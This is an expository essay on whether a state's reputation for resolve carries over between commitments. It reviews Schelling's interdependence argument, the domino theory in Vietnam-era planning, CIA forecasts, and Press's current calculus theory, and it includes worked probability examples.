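# Reputation for Resolve and the Interdependence of Commitments

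## What a reputation for resolve is and how a past retreat could matter

In international politics, a state's reputation for resolve is what others believe, based on its past behavior, about its willingness to accept the losses and risks of conflict. Scholars have argued since the Cold War over whether such reputations form and whether they change anyone's decisions. Their central question is whether backing down in one confrontation makes a state's later threats less believable. Many Cold War strategists thought so, even when those threats involved a different opponent or region. They held that a state's conduct on one commitment changes how much others believe its other commitments, a claim scholars call the interdependence of commitments.

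Scholars often treat Vietnam as the classic case of using force to protect a reputation for resolve, according to NIDS's *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a short history of the debate from the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. If the strategists were right, a retreat does harm beyond the immediate dispute, and a government should take that harm into account. Otherwise, governments have lost lives and spent money to impress observers who did not judge them by their past retreats.

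### Resolve, credibility and reputation

Resolve is how far an actor will accept the losses and risks of conflict to get what it wants in a dispute. It depends partly on the situation, meaning what is at stake and the likely losses from fighting, and partly on the actor's own traits. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2022) draws on research that ties a leader's willingness to fight to patience, tolerance of risk, concern with honour and willpower. Outsiders cannot see any of this directly. During the Cold War, nobody could know in advance whether an American president would risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Berlin.

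Credibility is how likely others think an actor is to carry out a threat or a promise. It can exist without any reputation. Most people would expect a country to defend its own capital, whatever it did in its last border dispute.

Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, use "reputation" to mean beliefs about an actor's lasting characteristics that are based on its earlier behaviour. An observer who expects a state to yield because it yielded last year is relying on reputation, while one who expects it to yield because its army is small is estimating its power. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, note that a state can have many reputations, such as for repaying its debts, standing by allies or retaliating ruthlessly. They advise writers to specify which trait they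 mean and who believes the state has it. They also argue that a reputation for resolve applies only to certain disputes, because a retreat does harm only where others thought resolve was at stake. Their example is the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, which both Japan and China claim. The United States would lose little by leaving the islands undefended if no one believed that its commitment to Japan covered them, but doing so would be harmful if China, Japan or even European governments believed that it did.

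A state's reputation is what observers believe about it, and observers can disagree. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan after months of Chinese warnings. China responded with military exercises around the island, fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and simulated a blockade. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many foreign observers took this as proof that China would use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that Beijing was unwilling to act on its threats. The paper also reports a survey that asked 13,051 people in 11 countries and territories near China what China would do in a crisis with their own country. Respondents expected more resolve from China if they rated its military and economic power highly or if they disliked it, and dislike predicted their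 answers about as strongly as perceived power did. This correlation cannot establish that the dislike came first, but the results suggest that China has different reputations among different observers.

Observers also form higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what the other side believes, including about them. Two governments may both think a third is weak while each assumes the other thinks the third is strong. Such beliefs matter because what each side does in a confrontation depends partly on what it expects the other to do. According to Dafoe and colleagues, if state A can convince state B that A expects B to give way, B will infer that A means to stand firm and may then give way.

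### Before a crisis and during one

Writers on deterrence call the party that holds a commitment the defender and the party deciding whether to test it the challenger. They also distinguish general from immediate deterrence. General deterrence discourages a challenge before any crisis exists. In *General deterrence*, Morgan (2009) describes a relationship in which one side would consider attacking if a good occasion arose, but the other keeps forces and issues warnings, so the first never gets past preliminary thoughts of attack. Immediate deterrence discourages an attack once a crisis is under way, after general deterrence has failed.

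Both stages occurred in a dispute over Venezuelan debts, which Fearon (2002) dates to 1903 in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*. German diplomats had made inquiries in Washington and expected no American resistance, so general deterrence failed and Germany sent gunships to make Venezuela pay. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large naval force in the Caribbean and let veiled warnings reach Berlin, and Germany accepted arbitration.

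A past retreat could most clearly matter at the first stage, before a crisis. The challenger then has no mobilisation or ultimatum to interpret and must rely on what it already believes about the defender. Fearon gives these beliefs great weight because they determine which challengers come forward at all.

### A worked example

The size of the effect is easier to discuss with numbers. The ones that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured these frequencies.

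Suppose that half of all defenders are resolute and stand firm 90% of the time when someone challenges them. The other half are less resolute and stand firm 40% of the time. A challenger that cannot tell which sort it faces expects resistance with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

Now the defender retreats in a dispute. Out of 200 such defenders, 100 are resolute and 10 of those retreat; 100 are less resolute and 60 of those retreat. That makes 70 retreats, only 10 of them by resolute defenders. The chance that this defender is resolute has therefore dropped from 1/2 to 1/7. In a second dispute just like the first, the challenger expects resistance with probability

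1/7 × 0.9 + 6/7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.47.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and Dafoe and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for modelling how observers learn. It also implies that observers who expect a defender to stand firm learn less from a stand than from a retreat. Had the defender stood firm, expected resistance would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.75, a gain of 0.10 compared with the loss of 0.18 after the retreat.

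Observers learn even less if irresolute states fight to appear resolved. Goldfien and colleagues note that a weakly resolved leader who expects more crises has a reason to do this now. The more often such leaders do so, the closer the 40% gets to the 90%, and the less anyone can infer from either outcome.

The next dispute, however, is seldom just like the last one. Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, accordingly treat the forming of a reputation in one crisis and its transfer to another as separate steps. Let t stand for transfer, the extent to which an observer applies a lesson from one dispute to a different one. At t = 1 the observer treats the new dispute as a repeat of the old; at t = 0 the old one has no bearing on it. Expected resistance in the new dispute is then

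0.65 − 0.179t.

What determines t is an empirical question. Goldfien and colleagues argue that much depends on whether standing firm requires similar sacrifices in the two settings, and they accept that even a domestic decision may affect a leader's reputation abroad. When Ronald Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, his national security adviser called it the president's first foreign policy decision.

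Expecting less resistance is not always enough to make a challenger attack. If a challenger would gain as much from a yielding defender as it would lose against a resisting one, it attacks only when it puts the chance of resistance below 0.5. The retreat lowers its estimate that far only if t exceeds 0.84. At t = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.56, so the challenger does not attack.

Myrick and Wang report that in an experiment in China in March 2022, reading about a weak American response to Russian aggression lowered participants' view of American resolve but did not change their attitudes toward Taiwan. Such attitudes are only loosely comparable to a government's decision.

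Other challengers have other thresholds:

| Gain if the defender yields, as a multiple of the loss if it resists | Attacks if expected resistance is below | Transfer needed for the retreat to trigger an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | None is enough |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.67 | Attacks even without a retreat |

Even at full transfer, the retreat changes the decision only for challengers whose possible gain is between about 0.9 and 1.9 times their possible loss. Those below that range stay away even after a retreat, and those above it would have challenged without one.

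Fearon's argument about selection depends on this sorting. Challengers who expect a fight and come forward anyway tend to want the prize badly, so a threat made during the crisis will rarely stop them. Austrian leaders expected Serbia to reject their ultimatum in 1914, so they learned nothing new from Serbia's mobilisation, even though it was credible. Challengers who come forward because they expect weakness are more often after easy gains, as Germany was in 1903, and a show of force may be enough to make them back down. A state with a damaged reputation could therefore face more challenges but also get a larger share of its challengers to back down. Anyone who studied only the crises, and ignored the quiet years between them, might conclude that the retreat had done no harm.

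### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement among scholars is about the size of t. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped Cold War deterrence theory, thought that a retreat in one place raised doubts nearly everywhere, which implies a t near 1. Few scholars now defend a value that high for all cases, and most agree that behavior in one dispute is better evidence about similar disputes than about different ones. They have not settled how quickly that evidence weakens as the region, issue, stakes or leader changes, or as time passes.

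Scholars also disagree about whether new information outweighs a defender's past behaviour. The political scientist Daryl Press argues that leaders judge a threat by the current power and interests behind it, a view known as current calculus theory. The example allows a rough test of how strong the new evidence would have to be. Suppose that a defender that once retreated mobilises in the new dispute, and that resolute defenders mobilise four times as often as others. At full transfer, expected resistance rises from 0.47 to 0.60, enough to deter the challenger with equal gains and losses. The old retreat still matters, because the same mobilisation by a defender with no record would have raised the figure to 0.80. If resolute defenders mobilised fifty times as often, the figures would be 0.85 with the retreat and 0.89 with no record, so the record would hardly matter.

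Practitioners seem to think that present strength deters better than a record of standing firm. *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* (2026), a commentary on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, appeared after critics had attacked the memorandum ending that year's war between the United States and Iran as a blow to American resolve. It reports a survey from 2022 and 2023 in which former US foreign policy officials ranked five ways of deterring China, with 5 as the most effective. Strengthening alliances averaged 3.4, conventional forces able to deny China a quick success 3.3, and standing firm in disputes with other countries 2.9. Standing firm fell to 2.4 when the question added that it would weaken those forces. Between 30 and 38 officials answered each version of the question, and their opinions are not direct evidence of what Chinese leaders infer.

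The effect of a retreat also depends on how observers explain it. In the example, resolute defenders retreated only 10% of the time, so the retreat was a strong sign of character. Psychologists would call an explanation based on character dispositional and one based on the actor's circumstances situational. If the challenger thinks the defender's position was so poor that half of all resolute states would also have retreated, expected resistance falls only from 0.65 to 0.63. Jonathan Mercer, another political scientist, argues that observers choose between these explanations according to whether they welcomed the act, so some reputations can hardly form. Jervis and colleagues see growing agreement that reputation matters, but they find that research still lacks a full account of how observers draw such inferences.

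Finally, the observers in the example may be learning about the state's honesty rather than its resolve: whether it does what it says, be that fighting or yielding. Dafoe and colleagues call this a signalling reputation, and it is useful because a state that has one can create a new commitment simply by announcing it. A retreat can show little resolve without showing dishonesty. A government that declares a distant territory not worth a war, and then lets it go, has shown little resolve over that territory but has kept its word. If it had threatened war over the territory before withdrawing, observers would have reason to doubt its next threat, even where its interests are greater.

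## The case that commitments are interdependent

In the worked example, a challenger with equal gains and losses attacked only if it applied the lesson of the retreat almost in full. The case for interdependence requires a much weaker effect, because a great power has many commitments, and a little damage to each may add up to more than the disputed place is worth. Schelling gave the classic statement in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote that American threats were linked because the United States was in effect telling Soviet leaders that it had to react in one place or they would not believe it would react in another.

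### Why fight over a place of little value

Suppose that a distant island is worth 1 unit to the defender and that fighting for it would cost 10. On those terms the defender should let it go. But suppose the defender also has 20 other commitments, that losing any of them would cost 50, and that giving up the island raises the chance of losing each by one percentage point. The expected loss elsewhere is then

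20 × 0.01 × 50 = 10.

Adding the island brings the total to 11, so fighting is now the better choice. These figures are invented too, and the result is sensitive to them. If the chance of losing each commitment rises by only half a percentage point, the total is 6 and the defender should leave.

In a deliberately absurd example, Schelling argued that if the United States gave up California, it could not persuade Soviet leaders that it would still fight for Oregon, Florida or Maine, because whatever principle justified giving up California would apply to them too. If Soviet forces then moved on Texas and the United States responded with an all-out attack, the Soviets would have some grounds for complaint, since the first retreat had effectively signaled that they could have it. Deterrence abroad therefore depends on giving places such as West Berlin some of the status that California has.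 The 7,000 American troops there could not have stopped the Soviet army, but they could die in a way that would force the United States to respond.

Schelling thought it would be bad if Europeans or Asians took Americans for cowards, but far worse if the Soviet leadership did, because American deterrence rested on Soviet expectations. *Selling Schelling Short*, a 2015 defence of Schelling in *Contemporary Security Policy*, traces this view to his earlier work on bargaining. A union that negotiates with many employers can justify refusing one of them a concession by pointing to what the others would then demand, while an employer with a single plant has no such excuse. Two parties who expect to keep bargaining with each other can point to their future negotiations in the same way.

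On this reading, Schelling's claim was limited. A reputation should matter most between opponents who expect to meet again, or in crises that closely resemble each other, and it never replaces power and interests. He wrote that saving face is not worth every sacrifice, although he thought the 30,000 American deaths in Korea were "undoubtedly worth it".

This defence limits the range of observers more than the range of places. Schelling had one main opponent in mind, but the commitments he linked ran from Berlin to Formosa (Taiwan). He suspected that if China had tried to conquer India in 1962, the United States would have been drawn in almost as surely as if it had had a treaty with India. It would have acted to restrain China and preserve confidence in American deterrence "all the way around the world to Europe", more than to meet an obligation to the Indians.

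### Why a government cannot simply disown a commitment

If the island is worth so little, the defender might try announcing that it does not care who holds it. Schelling considered this for Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held after they fled to Taiwan. The United States had never set out to defend Quemoy and might have preferred the Communists to take it in 1949. By 1958 the Communists were threatening the island, Chiang had moved many of his best troops there, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles held that leaving under duress would do the United States too much harm. Schelling thought Dulles could not have escaped the commitment by declaring that nobody cared about Quemoy. If the United States could cancel a commitment just by saying so, the commitment was never worth anything, and observers would have concluded the same about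 other American commitments.

Dropping even a partial commitment hurts a state. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, American officials argued that it had not violated their essential rights, but many people who had expected more from them were disappointed. Soviet leaders had a similar problem over Cuba. In September 1962 they warned that an attack on the island would start a war. When President Kennedy announced a naval blockade the following month, they called it piracy and treated it as an affront to Cuba, which reduced the pressure on them to respond.

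The defender cannot fully control which places observers link. Schelling doubted that any number of treaties could identify the United States with Pakistan as closely as with Britain. The link holds only if Soviet leaders would lose respect for other American commitments after the United States failed Pakistan, Americans know this, and Soviet leaders know that Americans know it. Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. Schelling complained that Western governments had helped to create a single Sino-Soviet bloc by talking about one for a decade, as if China belonged to the Soviet Union the way California belongs to the United States. American speeches could likewise strengthen the link between American commitments. If a president said that peace everywhere depended on one small country, losing that country would do more damage.

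### Two ways for dominoes to fall

Politicians usually put the argument more simply, as a row of falling dominoes. The image covers two different processes. In one, a communist victory spreads to neighbouring countries through physical or political contact, for example because the new regime gives rebels across the border arms and refuge. In the other, observers conclude that the defender lacks the will to fight, and they act on that conclusion wherever they are.

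President Dwight Eisenhower made the domino image famous at a press conference in April 1954. He was thinking mainly of effects that could occur without anyone changing their mind about American resolve. History Collection's *Today in History* quotes his prediction that once someone knocks over the first domino, the last is certain to "go over very quickly". He named Burma, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Indonesia as the dominoes after Indochina. He also worried that Japan would have to turn to the communist countries if it lost the region as a trading area.

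President Harry Truman relied on the second process when he defended intervention in Korea in 1950, saying that failing to respond "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, believed that Western allies were close to panic as they waited to see whether the United States would act. Jonathan Mercer's research suggests that Acheson misread them. In Mercer's account, which Appel reprints in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, accepted that Korea was distant "but nonetheless an obligation", and the French feared that American resolve would start a major war over a place of little strategic importance. This evidence is limited because it concerns allies, whereas Schelling cared most about Moscow, and because the United States decided to fight within days, so nobody can know what the allies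 would have thought if it had refused.

Different measures stop the two processes. Fighting a long war and losing it leaves communist forces on the next country's border, but it may still convince observers that the defender will suffer for its commitments. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense under President Lyndon Johnson, planned for Vietnam with this in mind. *American Goals* (2017), a classroom summary of his views, includes a list in which protecting the American reputation as a guarantor against subversion is one aim and avoiding a domino effect is another. In a draft memorandum of 24 March 1965, *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), he weighted the aims:

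| US aim in Vietnam | Weight |
|---|---|
| Avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the US reputation as a guarantor | 70% |
| Keep South Vietnam, and then adjacent territory, out of Chinese hands | 20% |
| Let the South Vietnamese enjoy a better, freer life | 10% |

The percentages were one official's shorthand, but he wrote them for colleagues, so the concern with reputation was more than a way to win public support for the war. McNaughton wrote that, however badly the region fared, the United States had to emerge as a "good doctor" that had kept its promises, taken risks, "gotten bloodied" and hurt the enemy. *Draft of Plan of Action for South Vietnam*, another planning paper of the period, similarly proposed a more visible effort to improve America's image as an ally "no matter what the ultimate outcome".

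McNaughton also listed ways to limit the damage if the war went badly. Officials could publicise everything that made South Vietnam a uniquely hopeless case, from its long, porous borders to its shortage of administrators, so that other governments would infer less from Vietnam about American resolve in other disputes. They could also use the next coup or anti-American outburst in Saigon as an occasion to leave, and start new efforts in countries such as Thailand and the Philippines.

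He nevertheless saw an overwhelming risk that an exit negotiated at that point would humiliate the United States, and warned that once American troops were in, withdrawing them without admitting defeat would be difficult. McNamara (1965), his superior as secretary of defense, wrote in July that withdrawal would almost certainly be humiliating and "very damaging to our future effectiveness on the world scene". George Ball, the under secretary of state, disagreed. In *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet Nam*, he argued that with careful planning the United States could leave without losing too much prestige, and that sending more troops would make leaving harder.

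### What the CIA expected, and what happened

By then the CIA had already answered Johnson's question about whether the rest of Southeast Asia would necessarily fall if Laos and South Vietnam came under North Vietnamese control, as HISTORY.com's *CIA report challenges "domino theory"* (2009) recounts. In *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"* (1964), the CIA did not expect a rapid chain of takeovers and thought that only Cambodia might succumb quickly.

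The memorandum rebuts only half of the domino theory, though popular accounts tend to present it as a rebuttal of the whole. The CIA analysts expected defeat to affect every country in the Far East at once, rather than spread from one to the next. They wrote that it would "seriously debase the credibility of US will and capability" to contain communism elsewhere in the area. They expected the damage to be especially great because Washington had committed itself so persistently and publicly, which is close to Schelling's view of how commitments become binding. But they thought that American bases on the islands from Japan to the Philippines would probably still deter open attack by China or North Vietnam, and that much would depend on what the United States did next.

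Three years later the agency was also less worried about reputation. Lawrence (2011), in *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam*, describes a report that the CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent to Johnson in a sealed envelope in September 1967. It drew on the opinions of more than thirty CIA officials, who judged the risks of failure "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated". They thought most West European governments would understand that the United States had far more at stake in Europe than in Vietnam.

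The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises the same report more darkly, as describing permanent international damage and then softening that description. Lawrence's reading better fits the passages he quotes, including the claim that great powers had "repeatedly absorbed setbacks" without permanently losing their role.

South Vietnam fell in the spring of 1975, about two years after a negotiated settlement. The forecasts compare with later events as follows:

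| Place | CIA forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Laos and Cambodia | 1964: Cambodia might fall quickly. 1967: both would fall | Communists took both in 1975 |
| Thailand | 1964: a shift towards neutralism and less cooperation with Washington | Recognised Communist China in 1975; US combat forces left in 1976; no communist takeover |
| Indonesia | 1964: bolder against Malaysia. 1967: anti-communists would stay in control | No communist takeover |
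| Philippines and Taiwan | 1964: no major change. 1967: both would hold, given US support | No communist takeover |
| Japan | 1964: more neutralist sentiment, small concessions. 1967: still aligned with Washington | Remained an ally |
| Western Europe | 1967: no false analogy with Vietnam | NATO survived |
| Soviet Union | 1967: its "usual caution" | Backed Cuban troops in Angola and Ethiopia; invaded Afghanistan in 1979 |

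Lawrence concludes that events unfolded almost exactly as the 1967 report had predicted. That is a fair description of how the allies behaved, but Soviet behavior fits the prediction less well.

The outcome is also weaker evidence about an early withdrawal than it may seem. By 1975 the Indonesian army had crushed the country's large communist party, the Soviet Union and China had become open enemies, and Washington had begun dealing with Beijing. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, argued that the American war had bought the region time. The United States had also fought for years before it left, as McNaughton's good doctor was supposed to do. But the record does contradict the fear of Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state. *Selling Schelling Short* quotes his statement that if the American commitment became unreliable, communist leaders would draw conclusions leading "to our ruin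 and almost certainly to a catastrophic war".

### What Soviet leaders inferred

Schelling's main claim was about Moscow, so the behaviour of allies is only indirect evidence about it. The political scientist Ted Hopf tested the claim in *Peripheral Visions* (1994) by studying what Soviet leaders and foreign policy specialists said in public about American victories and defeats in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. The version of deterrence theory he tested held that the United States had to defend even trivial territory, because Soviet leaders would draw conclusions about American resolve elsewhere from a retreat there.

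Hopf found that Soviet officials inferred nothing from American conduct in the Third World about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. After Vietnam, they were more interested in the prospects for détente than in toppling American allies. According to Mercer's summary, which Appel also reprints, they did not think the United States irresolute for abandoning Vietnam, but were surprised that it had sacrificed so much for something they considered marginal to its interests.

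Hopf's evidence is a serious problem for the strong form of the theory. He examined the observers Schelling had in mind, so the objection that reputations matter only between regular opponents does not apply. However, the Soviet officials were surprised that the Americans did not give up sooner, which gave them reason to think the Americans more resolved than before, at least over places of that sort. The evidence therefore suggests that losing a long and costly war did little harm to the American reputation in Moscow. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a quick retreat, which the United States did not make in Vietnam.

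Public statements also don't always reflect what leaders believe. A Soviet leader might have exaggerated American strength to justify military spending, or American decline to encourage an ally. Daryl Press later looked for similar inferences in governments' private deliberations and found almost none.

Defenders of the theory reply that Soviet conduct is better evidence than Soviet speeches. In late 1975, months after Saigon fell, the Soviet Union armed one side in Angola's civil war and supported the Cuban troops fighting for it. In 1977 and 1978 it armed Ethiopia and supported Cuban troops there, and in December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan. A domino theorist would have predicted roughly this behavior from an opponent that had just seen the United States lose.

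The sequence has other explanations. Cuba decided on its own initiative to send combat troops to Angola. In December 1975 the US Senate voted to cut off covert aid to Cuba's opponents there, so Moscow had direct evidence of American policy in Angola and did not need to infer it from Vietnam. The Vietnam War did much to bring about that vote, but it did so by making Americans less willing to intervene, so Soviet leaders were observing a real change in resolve. Staying in Vietnam longer to protect America's reputation might have made Americans even less willing to intervene elsewhere.

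The Soviet decision to invade Afghanistan had local causes. In March 1979 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, refused to send troops, partly because an invasion would wreck détente and a new arms control treaty. By December the treaty had stalled in the Senate, so the Soviets had less to lose, and their leaders feared that the Afghan ruler, Hafizullah Amin, would turn to Washington.

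This conduct does not contradict Hopf's central finding either, since Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan were all outside the regions where he found American credibility intact. At most, it supports the narrower claim that a defeat in the Third World may encourage challenges elsewhere in the Third World. Such an effect would matter to a government with many commitments there, but it would not justify fighting in Vietnam to protect Berlin.

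### When dominoes should fall

*Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991), a collection edited by Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder, examines when either process should operate. For neighbouring countries, much depends on whether a threatened state bandwagons (joins the stronger side) or balances (arms and seeks allies against that side). If states usually balance, a conquest produces resistance and the dominoes stop falling. Weak states with no ally within reach are more likely to bandwagon. Dominoes are also more likely to fall where attacking is easier than defending and each conquest supplies the means for the next. Laos and Cambodia, which were weak and already had strong communist insurgencies, fit this description far better than Japan did.

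Inferences about resolve depend on what observers had expected, how they explain the retreat and how similar the next dispute is. Jervis argued that a government that believes the domino theory will try to make up for a defeat by being tougher the next time. An opponent that understands this should expect more resistance after a retreat, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

The United States behaved in this way in May 1975. Two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*, and President Gerald Ford responded with force, partly to show that the country was still resolute. The Senate voted on Angola seven months later, so by the end of the year Soviet leaders had recent evidence for both expectations.

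## The case that credibility rests on present power and interests

Soviet leaders could also have ignored both Vietnam and the *Mayaguez*, and judged whether the United States would fight in a new dispute by what it had at stake there and what forces it could bring. Daryl Press's current calculus theory holds that leaders in a crisis do almost exactly this. *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*, a Dartmouth College news item (Marquez 2014), reproduces Press's statement that others will believe a country's threat if the country has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so, even if it has bluffed before.

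He contrasts it with past actions theory, his name for a strict version of the interdependence claim in which leaders judge an enemy's threats by its history of keeping or breaking commitments.

### What the theory predicts

Suppose a state threatens war over a city. In current calculus theory, observers expect the state to act if they estimate that the city is worth more to it than the losses it would suffer by fighting. The city's value depends on the state's interests, and the losses depend mostly on the balance of power. If the city is worth 8 and the losses would be 5, observers believe the threat. If the other side rearms and the expected losses rise to 12, they stop believing it. They do not consider whether the state carried out its last threat.

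Power means the ability to carry out the particular threat without unacceptable losses, so a large army adds little credibility if it cannot reach the place where it would have to fight.

In many crises both theories make the same prediction, so the outcome can't show which is right. They differ when a state's record is at odds with its present power and interests. Press expects observers to believe a threat from a state with a poor record if it has strong forces and a lot at stake, and to doubt one from a state with a good record if it has neither. If he is right, a government can abandon a minor commitment without weakening its major ones. *Fighting for Credibility* (Harvey and Mitton, 2016) quotes his conclusion that the blood and wealth countries spend on maintaining their record are wasted.

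### How Press tested it

In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, Press searched American and British archives for evidence that officials based their assessments on past Soviet actions and evidence that they based them on current power and interests. He also traced how Soviet credibility changed over several years of threats. A HuffPost commentary on his book explains that Press used transcripts and declassified memos of high-level decisions, whereas Hopf had relied on public statements.

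Three invented remarks illustrate how Press classifies the reasons leaders gave. "He bluffed last time, so he is bluffing now" supports past actions theory. "He has twenty divisions around the city and badly wants it" supports current calculus theory. "He let the last deadline pass, so the city cannot matter much to him" is about interests, but the speaker infers them from past conduct. Press accepts that such reasoning would be evidence for reputation.

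The theories make different predictions for his three sets of crises:

| Who was judging whom | The record so far | Prediction from past actions | Prediction from power and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany judging Britain and France, 1938–39 | They had protested at German expansion without fighting | Little belief in 1938, less in 1939 | Belief while the Allies are stronger, doubt once Germany pulls ahead |
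| The US and Britain judging the Soviet Union over Berlin, 1958–61 | Moscow let its deadlines pass | Belief falls with each deadline | Belief rises as Soviet power grows |
| The US judging the Soviet Union over Cuba, 1962 | Four years of unfulfilled threats over Berlin | Officials expect another bluff | Officials take Soviet threats seriously |

### Germany before the war

By the summer of 1938 Hitler had rearmed Germany, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland and annexed Austria, and Britain and France had not fought to stop him. Several German generals still took Allied threats over Czechoslovakia seriously, which they should not have done if they were judging the Allies by this record. Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, warned that an attack would bring in Britain and France and that Germany would lose, and he resigned in August. Press (2004) found in *The Credibility of Power*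 that German leaders believed Allied threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany.

The evidence from 1938 is more useful than the evidence from 1939. After the Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, both the Allies' record and their military position were worse. Research by the historian Williamson Murray, summarised by the International Churchill Society, found that the military balance moved enormously in Germany's favour after Munich. Whether credibility rests on past behaviour or on present power, German leaders should therefore have taken Allied threats less seriously in 1939, so only the leaders' reasons can show which theory is right about that year.

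On 22 August 1939 Hitler told his commanders that their enemies were "little worms" whom he had seen at Munich. In the same speech he claimed that British rearmament was mere propaganda, that the Allies had no means of helping Poland, and that he was about to reach an agreement with Stalin. Most of his case was about power, as Press would expect. But Hitler, who was the one deciding on war, also inferred his enemies' character from how they had behaved at Munich.

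Britain and France declared war twelve days later. This is consistent with Press's theory, which is about how leaders judge threats and accepts that they can judge them wrongly.

### Berlin

By November 1958 there had been no major crisis over Berlin for almost ten years, as George and Smoke (1974) note in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*. That month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to withdraw their troops from West Berlin. If they refused, he would give East Germany control of their access routes to the city. The deadline passed, and Khrushchev did not carry out his threat.

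Khrushchev repeated his demand, with another six-month deadline, when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. If American officials had learned from the first deadline, they should have worried less about the second. Kennedy instead activated 150,000 reservists, asked Congress for more defence spending and sent General Lucius Clay, the hero of the 1948–49 Berlin airlift, to the city, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Summer of '61*. Khrushchev dropped the second deadline that October.

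Press concludes from the archives that years of unfulfilled threats did not damage the Soviets' credibility at all. Their credibility grew between 1958 and 1962, as he had predicted from the balance of power and interests. This is his best case because credibility rose while the Soviet record of carrying out threats got worse.

Kennedy's preparations are weaker evidence than the private assessments. Losing Berlin or stumbling into a nuclear war would have been so terrible that a president who thought there was only a one in ten chance that Khrushchev would act would still have had reason to call up troops. The same problem affects the HuffPost commentary's argument that governments would have paid little attention to North Korean threats if they judged by past actions.

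The upward trend is also consistent with a smaller effect of reputation. Suppose that growing Soviet strength alone would have raised the perceived chance of Soviet action from 30% to 60%, but that the missed deadline lowered it by 10 points. Officials' estimate would still have risen to 50%, even though Moscow's record had reduced its credibility. The trend is strong evidence that the record did not dominate their judgement, but to show that it had no influence, Press must rely on the reasons officials gave.

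### Cuba

By the time American officials discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, Khrushchev had spent four years making threats over Berlin without carrying them out. The officials still feared that he was about to act there, although past actions theory implies that they should have expected him to back down again. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, explained why in a statement quoted by H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians. He said the government had tended to think that the missiles were probably meant mainly for a showdown over Berlin in late November, when Khrushchev was due in the United States and the missiles would be ready.

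This fits current calculus theory well. The Soviet Union had far stronger conventional forces around Berlin than the Western allies did, and it clearly cared about the city, so officials could reasonably fear Soviet action there whatever had happened to the earlier deadlines.

The discussions did include references to earlier Soviet conduct. On 19 October Kennedy told his military chiefs that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets a clear line to take Berlin, and he compared this with 1956, when they crushed the Hungarian uprising while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. Researchers have to judge whether Kennedy was describing a ruthless opponent, which would support past actions theory, or only the kind of opportunity that a Western attack elsewhere would create.

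Khrushchev's record over Berlin was also evidence of his interests. He had not carried out his ultimatums, but he probably wanted the city a great deal, since he kept issuing them over it. The record could therefore have made officials less confident that he would keep to a deadline while raising their estimate of what he had at stake.

### Leaders guard a record they ignore in others

In the same archives, Press found American and British officials worrying constantly about their own reputation. They assumed that Moscow would judge them by their past conduct, although they did not judge Moscow that way. If leaders on both sides behave this way, they make sacrifices to protect reputations that their adversaries ignore.

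The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* offers two explanations for why leaders worry about credibility. They may see their opponents as more aggressive than themselves, and so imagine that any sign of weakness will invite an attack. Or, when they talk about foreign observers, they may mainly be worried about hard-liners at home, who can use a supposed loss of credibility to make a policy look like a worse failure than it was.

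The purpose of the meetings may also explain part of the difference. Officials in a crisis are choosing what their own government should do, so they discuss how each option would affect its reputation. They cannot change what the opponent did in the past, so they would have less reason to discuss it, even if they had taken it into account long before.

### Interests in a larger set of crises

Press studied a few crises closely. In *The sources of threat credibility in extended deterrence* (2001), Vesna Danilovic used statistics to test a similar idea on deterrence involving major powers between 1895 and 1985. Extended deterrence means threatening to fight to protect another country. One school of strategists, following Schelling, emphasised techniques for making such threats believable, such as deliberately raising the risk of war. Danilovic compared this approach with the view that some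 threats are inherently credible because the defender has obvious interests in the place it is protecting.

She measured those interests by the major power's stake in the region of the dispute. Regional interests had strong and statistically significant effects on whether an immediate deterrence crisis began and how it ended. In her data, they also predicted success better than reputation did. A major power defending a country in a region where it has little at stake therefore cannot compensate with signals alone.

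Danilovic found that obvious interests still affected the outcomes of crises, which is a little surprising given Fearon's argument about selection. If such interests have already kept the less determined challengers away, they should matter less once a crisis is under way.

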